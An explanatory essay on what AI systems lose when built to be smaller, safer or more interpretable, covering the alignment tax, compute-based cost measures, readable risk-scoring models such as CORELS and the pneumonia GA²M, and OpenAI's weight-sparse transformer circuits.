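# What AI systems lose and gain when they are built to be smaller, more transparent or more accurate

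## What is traded, and how the cost is measured

Most companies that build general-purpose AI try to make each new model as capable as their budget allows. People in the field call the strongest models available at a given date frontier models. Some developers also want a model that runs on a laptop, or one whose workings a person can follow, or one that makes fewer false statements or refuses to help with a crime. Such a constraint usually means giving something up, since it rules out designs and training methods the developer could otherwise have used. The size of the loss depends partly on what one measures and what one compares the model with.

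### Four properties

Capability is how well a system performs across tasks. Accuracy is narrower. It is the share of questions the system answers correctly. A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low can make fewer errors without getting more answers right, so the error rate is a separate measure. Safety here means that the system rarely produces harmful output or helps a user to do harm. Transparency is how well a person can find out how the system arrived at an output. A small or "open" model is not necessarily transparent or safe.

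GPT-OSS-20B is a fairly small model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has published its weights, the roughly 20 billion numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. The model is still opaque, because the file contains no explanation of what any of those numbers is for. It is also comparatively safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) measured how often attacks drew harmful output from 32 models with about 3 to 235 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B was among the three safest, so size alone did not determine safety.

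A readable model can still be inaccurate. For example, a lender's rule that refuses every applicant under 25 is easy to understand, but it turns away many people who would have repaid.

Capability and truthfulness can also move in opposite directions within one model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested an add-on of adjustable strength that pushes a model towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. At zero strength, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 56.4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common falsehoods. At a strength of 2, the mathematics score fell to 65.5 and the TruthfulQA score rose to 61.1. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B gained more on TruthfulQA (54.3 to 61.1) and lost much less in mathematics (57.0 to 54.7), so the size of the trade-off varies between models.

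Better instruction-following can make a model safer with some prompts and less safe with others. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human ratings of its answers. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text.

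### Parameters, compute, loss and superposition

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Training runs the model over a large body of text and repeatedly nudges the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities.

Prediction loss measures how well this has worked, and lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in ten gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, preferably from text it did not train on. Researchers like the measure because it tends to fall smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computation, while scores on individual tests can change abruptly.

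Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. One common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

An engineer can print every parameter and intermediate value of such a network and still be unable to explain one of its answers. One proposed reason is superposition. If a network has to represent more features of its input (such as the text being in French or a bracket being open) than it has neurons, it cannot give each feature its own neuron. It can instead represent each feature as a pattern across several neurons and let the patterns overlap.

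For example, two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, using the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. Projecting the two neurons' values onto a feature's direction, and setting any negative result to zero, gives that feature's reading. When only A is present, A reads 1, while B and C come to −½ and are set to zero, so all three readings are correct. The same is true when only B or only C is present. If A and B occur together, however, each reads ½ instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only when most features are absent most of the time. It also makes individual neurons harder to interpret, because the first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

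Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey the ways round this. Post-hoc methods use a separate tool to explain a finished network. Most of these tools only approximate the network, so the explanation may not be faithful to what the model computes. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design. Under the survey's test for such a model, the readable parts must be part of the computation itself, so that changing them directly changes the output. These designs can be harder to train and can limit what the model can express. Gao and colleagues also point out that removing many of a network's connections does not guarantee clarity, since the features that remain may still have no stable meaning for a human reader.

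### The alignment tax

Alignment means making an AI system do what its designers or users intend. The alignment tax is the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one that is equally useful. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the maximum tax, where aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

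Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that a safe artificial general intelligence would need extra code and testing, and that its builders could not always take the fastest route. He estimated that this would add at least 50% to development time or two years, whichever was less. Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano was concerned with lost competence more than lost time. He wanted a word for what people give up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what they want.

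In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their simplest alignment method was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Small models got worse at tasks such as writing code when given the prompt, presumably because it confused them. Large models did about as well with it as without it.

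Ouyang and colleagues found that alignment training made InstructGPT worse at reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. They reversed much of it by mixing text like that used in the original training into the alignment stage, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on several tests. Sometimes alignment training improves performance. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a forum post, quotes a later Anthropic paper in which training on human feedback badly damaged small models but improved some scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter ones.

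The same post raises an objection that applies to all these figures: training on human feedback may add negligible safety, and may stop working on far more capable models. Since a precaution that does nothing can have a very low tax, the tax means little unless the safety gain is also measured. The evidence on that gain is mixed. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards made it reason less well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such work, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and does not treat a loss of usefulness as inevitable. That seems the right reading, given how much results vary by model and method.

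### Units of cost

The simplest unit is the benchmark point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

Δ = Φ(θ before) − Φ(θ after)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests and θ stands for the model's parameters before and after safety training. A gain counts as a negative tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning in nearly the same way but records a gain as no tax at all. Points are easy to report and awkward to interpret. Qwen's fall from 82.2 to 65.5 in mathematics is 16.7 points, which is a fifth of its correct answers, or nearly a doubling of its errors.

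Designers of new kinds of network often train the new design and an ordinary one with the same amount of compute and report the gap in loss. The gap is precise, but few people have a feel for what a loss of 2.1 instead of 2.0 means in use, so it helps to ask how many times as much compute, k, the new design needs to match the ordinary one's loss.

The two units can be converted into each other if loss follows a power law. Suppose an ordinary model trained with compute C has loss L = aC⁻ᵇ. A design that needs k times the compute to reach the same loss performs like an ordinary model trained on C/k, so at equal compute its loss is higher by a factor of kᵇ. When b is small, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With b = 0.05, a loss 5% higher means that k is about 2.7, and a loss 12% higher means that k is nearly 10.

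Finished models allow a similar conversion. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, suggests counting the extra compute an aligned model needs when answering to match the unaligned model. If it must attempt every task twice and keep the better result, the tax is 100%. (He puts four attempts on a tenth of tasks at 40%, but by the rule of his first example it should be 30%, because only three of the four attempts are extra.) He also counts time to deployment and development effort, which for InstructGPT he guesses at 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds difficulty of implementation, on the reasonable ground that developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their existing training process.

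Time should be measured separately from capability and price. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) imagines a race in which the first sufficiently powerful system wins everything. A project loses that race if its system arrives 100 days late, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price.

Delay can be derived from k. Let frontier training compute grow by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it is C₀gᵗ. A developer who spends all of that on a design needing k times the compute gets the capability of an ordinary model trained on C₀gᵗ/k. Ordinary frontier models reached that level d years earlier, when

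C₀gᵗ⁻ᵈ = C₀gᵗ/k

which gives gᵈ = k, and so

d = ln k / ln g.

The research institute Epoch AI reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, so g is about 5. With k = 10, the delay is ln 10 / ln 5 = 2.30/1.61, or about 1.4 years. For OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, where k is 100 to 1,000, the delay would be about 2.9 to 4.3 years.

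The result is sensitive to g. Epoch AI also notes that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That means compute grew by a factor of at most 1.55 a year, which with k = 10 would lengthen the 1.4 years to more than five. Yet those models improved a great deal, largely through better methods, which the formula leaves out. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new techniques for training models to reason cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance about tenfold.

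Suppose better algorithms triple the value of each unit of compute every year. If the constrained design benefits equally, the delay with g = 5 and k = 10 shrinks to ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months. If the improvements work only on ordinary networks, k grows and the constrained design falls further behind every year.

The formula also leaves out running costs. A model can reach a given capability on schedule and still cost ten times as much per answer. The formula counts only the final training run, too. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its total development, including experiments, probably used more. A design that few people have tried is likely to need many experiments.

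Another indicator is how long smaller models take to match the frontier. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. That lag reflects every difference between the two groups of models, including size, so it does not isolate the effect of any single constraint.

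### The choice of comparison

Whether a change counts as a loss or a gain can depend on the baseline, as with InstructGPT. The 175-billion-parameter version scored lower on some reading and translation tests than the same model did before alignment, but human raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

InstructGPT can also be compared with a model trained using the same total compute. The main alignment run took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of GPT-3's 3,640. If OpenAI had used that compute for more ordinary training, the power law above predicts that loss would have fallen by less than 0.1%. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On that measure the alignment tax was heavily negative, though the raters were about 40 contractors judging the kind of requests that OpenAI's customers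 sent, and the compute figures leave out the cost of the contractors.

InstructGPT would perform much worse than the best model available today, but age and budget account for most of that gap, so the comparison is almost useless for measuring how much performance is lost to alignment. Customers still compare models this way. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of a constraint needs to compare the constrained model with the same model without the constraint, or with an ordinary model built for the same money.

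Even "the same model without it" can refer to different baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* starts from the raw pre-trained model, while *SAVeR$^2$* starts from a reasoning model just before its safety training. The raw model has not yet learned to follow instructions, so a score measured against it can mix the effect of safety training with the effects of everything else the developer did after pre-training.

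Whether a given tax is acceptable also depends on who pays it. Leike thinks that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a rival. He would accept a far higher tax for AI systems that do alignment research. If the research for each new generation of models would cost 1% of that generation's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to 11%.

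## Readable scoring models for courts, hospitals and lenders

Courts, hospitals and banks use models that score people for risk. The data are usually a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or number of previous arrests, and the model makes a prediction from each row. These models are far smaller than language models, so it is easy to measure any accuracy lost by making them transparent. A researcher can train a readable model and an opaque one on the same rows and count the errors each makes.

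*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for preferring readable models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She thinks the common assumption that black boxes are more accurate is often false for tables whose columns mean something. On such data, she writes, neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) often do no better than a short list of if-then rules or logistic regression, which gives each column a fixed weight and adds up the results.

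She also distrusts post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

Rudin's third point is that most comparisons use a fixed dataset, while people who build models in practice keep improving their data. She worked on predicting electrical failures under the streets of New York, using records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data, and correcting those errors helped much more than changing the algorithm. She gives no figure for that improvement. A team with an opaque model could also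 have cleaned its data, but with fewer clues about where to look.

Readable models take more work to build. Someone who knows the field has to decide what "readable" means there, and the search for a good short model can be computationally hard. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile because a flawed decision about bail or surgery is worse than spending more of an analyst's time. She says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Her experience covers healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data often come in tables.

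### A short rule list and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It takes more than 130 pieces of information, many of them from a questionnaire, and returns a score from 1 to 10. The company that sells it does not publish the formula.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared COMPAS with lists of rules that their algorithm, CORELS, had found. (Rudin is one of the authors.) This is one of the lists:

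1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new offence.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict no new offence.

The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. Prosecutors charged 46% of them with a new crime within two years. The researchers split the people into ten groups, trained CORELS on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. The ten lists were nearly identical, and their average accuracy was 66.5%. COMPAS was 66.0% accurate when a score of 5 or more counted as a prediction of a new offence. The difference is about 35 people out of 6,907, so the two are best treated as equally accurate.

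CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.005, as in this experiment, an extra rule must cut the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in a training set, to be worth including. CORELS builds lists from the top down. Each rule applies only to people whom the rules above it did not catch, so adding rules cannot undo earlier mistakes. If a partial list's mistakes plus its length penalty already exceed the total for the best complete list found, CORELS discards it and every list that begins with it. When no lists remain to check, CORELS has proved that no list built from the same conditions does better on the training data. Without this proof, a disappointing result might only mean that the search had missed a good list.

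The comparison is imperfect because CORELS learned from people in the same county as those it was tested on, an advantage that COMPAS probably did not have, and because reducing a ten-point score to yes or no discards information. It is also weak evidence on whether complexity helps, since COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning method, and that it would apparently be readable if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues provide better evidence, because they also ran random forests, boosted trees and six other methods on the Broward data and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

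None of these methods is very accurate. Predicting "no new offence" for everybody would be right 54% of the time, and the best methods improve on that by only about 12 percentage points. Whether a person commits another crime, and whether the police find out, presumably depends on many things that the table leaves out.

Like COMPAS, the short list also wrongly predicted new offences more often for black defendants than for white ones, and missed new offences more often for white defendants. ProPublica, a news organisation, had concluded from this pattern that COMPAS was racially biased. The rule lists never used race, even when the researchers allowed it. They did use age and prior offences, and on average the black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records (4.4 crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). The lists may still be unfair, as Angelino and colleagues acknowledge,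 but anyone can see what produces the difference and argue about it.

Short models leave less room for data-entry mistakes, a practical advantage that accuracy on clean data does not capture. If a clerk gets 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and 3% with three.

A judge may want a probability, not just a yes or no. RiskSLIM, an algorithm Rudin also helped develop, produces scoring models that people can work out by hand. One of its models adds a point for each of four facts, including two or more prior arrests and an age of 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for people aged 40 or over. A total of 1 means a 50% chance of re-arrest within three years, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

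In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues applied newer methods to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 columns and covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died.

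Their main model, called GA²M, adds up a separate curve for each column:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function g converts a probability to a scale on which effects add, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve a doctor can view on a graph. The age curve runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. The last sum covers pairs of columns that matter in combination, each shown as a coloured map. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 graphs in all. Without the pairs, the model is an ordinary generalized additive model (GAM).

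The researchers compared models by AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The curve plots the share of deaths that a model correctly flags against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, as the threshold for "high risk" changes. The researchers also tested the models on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

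| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

GA²M matched or beat the opaque models on both tasks. But the pneumonia test set contained only about 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.01. The exact ranking of the five models is less certain than it looks from AUCs given to four decimal places. The table does show a loss of accuracy for the simplest model, logistic regression, which came last on both tasks.

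That loss of accuracy was larger in the 1990s. On another of the project's datasets, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. The project chose logistic regression anyway, because a rule-learning program had produced a rule predicting that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The rule that asthmatic patients were at lower risk matched the data. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, which prevented many deaths. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, and that intensive care reduces this to 5%. The hospital's records contain only the 5%, which is well below the 11% death rate for all pneumonia patients. A model trained on those records will rate asthmatics as low-risk, and a hospital that follows it will send them home,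 where 20% of them would die.

The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. With GA²M, a doctor can find the asthma graph and set it to zero or redraw it.

Caruana and colleagues then found two more suspicious graphs, showing that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk of death. They suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The abstract of Caruana's later talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, added heart disease to the list. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody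 had known of any problem besides asthma until the team looked at the new model's graphs.

An accuracy test cannot reveal this kind of error. Test patients from the same hospitals received the same treatment, so a model scores better if it reproduces the pattern, as Caruana (2022) points out. Repairing the model could make it safer even if its AUC fell. Whether it needs repair depends on its use. Caruana thinks the original model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to change that care needs to know what would happen if it changed.

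In the pneumonia case, the AUC table supports Rudin's view that a readable model need not be less accurate. The asthma story shows that measured accuracy can be misleading, which would be a reason to prefer a readable model even if it scored a little worse. But a readable model only helps if somebody with medical knowledge examines its graphs, and experiments on whether people catch errors this way have had mixed results.

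### The Rashomon set

Rudin offers a mathematical reason why accurate readable models might be common. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the error of model f on the data, and f\* the model in F with the lowest error. The Rashomon set consists of all models that are nearly as good:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}

If the best model is wrong 33% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 34% of the time. The name comes from a film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same crime.

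Many different models can fit noisy data about equally well, which tends to make this set large. Rudin takes the similar scores of very different algorithms as a sign that this often happens. In the Broward study, each test group had about 690 people. At an accuracy of 66.5%, that gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the test could not reliably separate models a point or two apart.

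When the data allow a large and varied set of models, that set probably includes a simple one. CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from in Broward County, enough to make about 1.8 million ordered lists of three (122 × 121 × 120). Even if only one list in 100,000 were nearly as accurate as the best model of any kind, there would be about 18 to choose from.

Rudin presents this argument about likelihood as a theory. The share of short lists that do well could be zero. Suppose a table has 20 yes-or-no columns, every combination is equally common, and the outcome is "yes" whenever an odd number of columns say yes. A rule that ignores even one column is then right only half the time, so no short list does well. The pattern is still easy to describe, so a simple model may exist that can't be written in the form the researcher has chosen.

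A Rashomon set can also be huge without containing anything simple. Engineers can train a large neural network many times from different random starting points and get many different networks of about the same accuracy, all unreadable. The argument requires good models to vary in ways that simpler functions can approximate, and having many good models does not guarantee that.

The choice of ε and L matters too. Angelino and colleagues also studied 325,800 occasions on which New York police frisked or searched someone for a suspected weapon. The police found one about 3.3% of the time, so a model that always predicts "no weapon" is 96.7% accurate. If ε is 3.3 points or more, that model is in the Rashomon set. It is as simple as a model can be, but it would miss every weapon. The researchers therefore measured the share of weapons found and the share of false alarms separately.

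Finally, models with the same average error can make different predictions for the same person. Two models that are wrong 33.5% and 34% of the time could in principle make different predictions for as many as two-thirds of people, so replacing one with the other could change many decisions but barely affect accuracy.

### Comparisons across many tables

Rudin's examples could be unrepresentative, and she had a hand in several of them. Broader comparisons mostly support her, with some qualifications.

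Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs to tune the models, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. An earlier comparison of five additive models and six common ones on 12 datasets, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, had reached a similar conclusion. This means that a more readable model does not always predict worse, but it may on some datasets, so someone choosing a model for a particular hospital still has to check.

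Newer designs can be readable with little loss of accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tables with readable internal features. It matched every black-box model tested on two datasets and did slightly worse than random forests and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, on another. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies TabICL, a network trained in advance on many tables and then applied to new ones, by replacing its last step with a weighted average of known outcomes. If past patients who died carry 30% of the weight for a new patient, the predicted risk of death is 30%, and a doctor can see which past patients those were. Across 55 datasets, this version was 82.88% accurate, within 0.2% of the original.

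That loss is very small, but the gain in transparency is also limited. The doctor can see which past patients counted and by how much, but not why the network's earlier layers represent them as similar to the new patient. Only the final step is interpretable by design, as Gao and colleagues use the term.

The largest recent study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested only readable models. It covered nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets and seven methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on another 79, with more than 700,000 training runs. The results show how much readable models differ from each other, but not how far they trail black boxes.

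The models differed widely in how well they predicted quantities. Explainable boosting machines, additive models much like GA²M, did best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, was close behind. Plain linear models were among the worst, especially where the true relationship was not a straight line. Adding squares and products of columns improved them but made their equations much longer. Readable models therefore still involve a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, even if the best of them rival a black box.

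For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines did slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes did poorly, but the rest overlapped too much to rank reliably. The researchers could not predict which method would do best from a dataset's size, balance and other properties, so they advise trying several. The overlap fits Rudin's observation that the choice of algorithm often matters little for such problems.

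The word "readable" also covers very different models. A person can memorise the Broward list, but the pneumonia model has 56 graphs. Much of the evidence that transparency does not reduce accuracy comes from additive models, and anyone who needs a shorter model may have to accept lower accuracy. Researchers have no agreed way to score readability. According to Billa and colleagues, decision trees scored low on the criteria that Kruschel and colleagues used, although most people find trees easy to follow.

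The clearest drawback in the study was longer computing time. An ordinary decision tree grows by choosing the question that looks best at each step and never revising earlier choices. GOSDT, like CORELS, searches for a model with the best possible balance between errors and size, in this case a tree. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but they took roughly 100 times as long to train. The difference hardly matters in absolute terms, since Billa and colleagues capped each final training run at 300 seconds on one processor core.

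CORELS can take much longer when the user wants longer models. Angelino and colleagues ran it on a set of 29,595 New York police searches and varied λ, the penalty for each rule. At 0.04, the best list had two rules, and CORELS took 0.6 seconds to find it and prove it was the best. At 0.01, the list had three rules and took 70 seconds. At 0.0025, it had six to ten rules and took about 27 minutes. CORELS had usually found the best list within the first minute and spent the rest of the time proving that nothing better existed, so a user who doesn't need a proof could stop much earlier.

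### Why tables are a special case

Models that use tabular data are readable largely because people have already summarised the raw records in columns with clear meanings. For example, "three prior offences" reduces a stack of court records to a number that everyone understands, so a rule based on that number is easy to understand too.

Images have no such columns. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which means much alone, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them. A rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is brighter than 90, predict sparrow" is short but explains nothing. As Rudin says, there is no point in asking for a model that uses few pixels. A useful model has to build its own features, such as edges, feathers and beaks, by combining thousands of pixels. If those features overlap in the network's neurons, as in the example of superposition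 above, nobody can identify them by looking at single neurons.

The meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A medical note that reads "no history of asthma" contains the word "asthma", and a model that gives each word a fixed weight will treat that word as evidence of asthma. Adding terms for pairs of words, as GA²M does for pairs of columns, quickly becomes unmanageable. The pneumonia table had 1,035 possible pairs, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion, and even those pairs don't capture word order or meanings that take three words to express.

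Language models also have more accuracy to lose than risk scores do. In Broward County, every method reached only around 66% accuracy, and a complicated model had little chance of doing better. Language models keep improving as developers add compute. Under the power law described earlier, even a slightly higher loss can be equivalent to a severalfold cut in training compute. A tolerance ε that is harmless in a risk score may therefore allow a large drop in a language model's capability.

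*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, acknowledges that tables and raw data such as images behave differently, but argues that vision models can also become much more interpretable without losing accuracy. Rudin's example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might find that the head resembles one clay-colored sparrow's head and the throat another's. It adds up the similarities for each species and picks the one with the highest total. The similarities therefore determine the answer rather than explaining it afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

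A display of that kind could expose some serious errors. Rudin mentions a chest X-ray network that was responding to the word "portable" in the images, which describes the X-ray machine, not the patient. If the network had shown which parts of the image it was matching, a radiologist might have noticed. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so the viewer learns that the network rated two patches as similar and has to guess whether the reason was colour, shape or something else.

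## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Rudin's bird classifier leaves its deeper layers opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the layers of small language models readable. (Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the project, is not the Gao who wrote the survey mentioned earlier.) Their method sets most of the network's weights, the parameters that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another, to zero. In an ordinary "dense" network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. When a neuron has only a few connections, a person has fewer to trace, and the network has less scope to spread one concept over many neurons, as it does under superposition.

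### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Like nearly all current language models, GPT-2 is a transformer, which carries a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. In these models, the list usually has 2,048 entries, called channels. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, whose neurons process each token separately. Both blocks read from the channels and add their results back.

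The team trained the models on Python code written by versions of GPT-4. At each training step, the optimiser adjusts the weights, and the program then sets all but the largest in each matrix, by absolute value, to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training, from all the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough.

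Even a model with so few connections is too big to understand all at once, so the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. For each task, they looked for the part of the model that performs it, which they call a circuit. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons and channels, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

A pruning algorithm finds the circuit by giving every node an on-off switch and setting the switches to minimise

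task loss + c × number of nodes left on.

The constant c works like the penalty on extra rules in CORELS. The algorithm switches a node off by freezing it at its average value over the training text, so the node can no longer respond to the prompt. The finished circuit must reach a task loss of 0.15, the same loss as giving the right answer a probability of 86% every time (e^−0.15). Unlike CORELS, this search can't prove that its result is the best one. It often left a few useless nodes behind, which the researchers removed by hand in the circuits they studied closely.

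### Two circuits

The simplest circuit in the paper closes Python strings and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A string can start with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. At the opening mark, the first MLP sets two channels. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark, while the "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

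A later attention block completes the computation. For each earlier token, attention multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by a number from the earlier one (the key) to get a score. It then averages a third number (the value) across those earlier tokens, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key, the classifier supplies the value, and the query is nearly constant.

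Suppose the opening mark scores 6 and 20 other tokens score 0. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so the opening mark gets 403/(403 + 20), or 95% of the weight. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the result is about +0.95 or −0.95, and the sign tells the model which mark to write. (These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the circuit.)

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. A detector activates at each opening bracket. An attention block averages the detector's activations over all the tokens so far, weighting them about equally, and stores the result in a channel as the "nesting depth". If the depth exceeds a threshold, a second attention block causes the model to output two brackets.

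The model counts brackets by averaging, which is unreliable, and knowing this helped the researchers predict when it would fail. Suppose the detector reads 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens averages 0.10, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. A flat list of the same length with one opening bracket averages 0.05, so the model correctly writes one. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average also falls to 0.05, and the model should leave out a bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model write an extra closing bracket, because it raises the average to 0.10.

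Both tricks worked, and the long lists fooled not only the pruned circuit but also the complete model and dense models of similar capability. This is some of the paper's best evidence, because the researchers used the circuit to find a failure they could then check in unpruned models.

These examples are probably more readable than most. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set, is only partly disentangled. The string circuit's components have 41 edges, 9 of which the circuit uses, and the team is optimistic that someone could understand them without knowing the task in advance. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges, and the team thinks that circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task.

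### Circuit size, capability and compute

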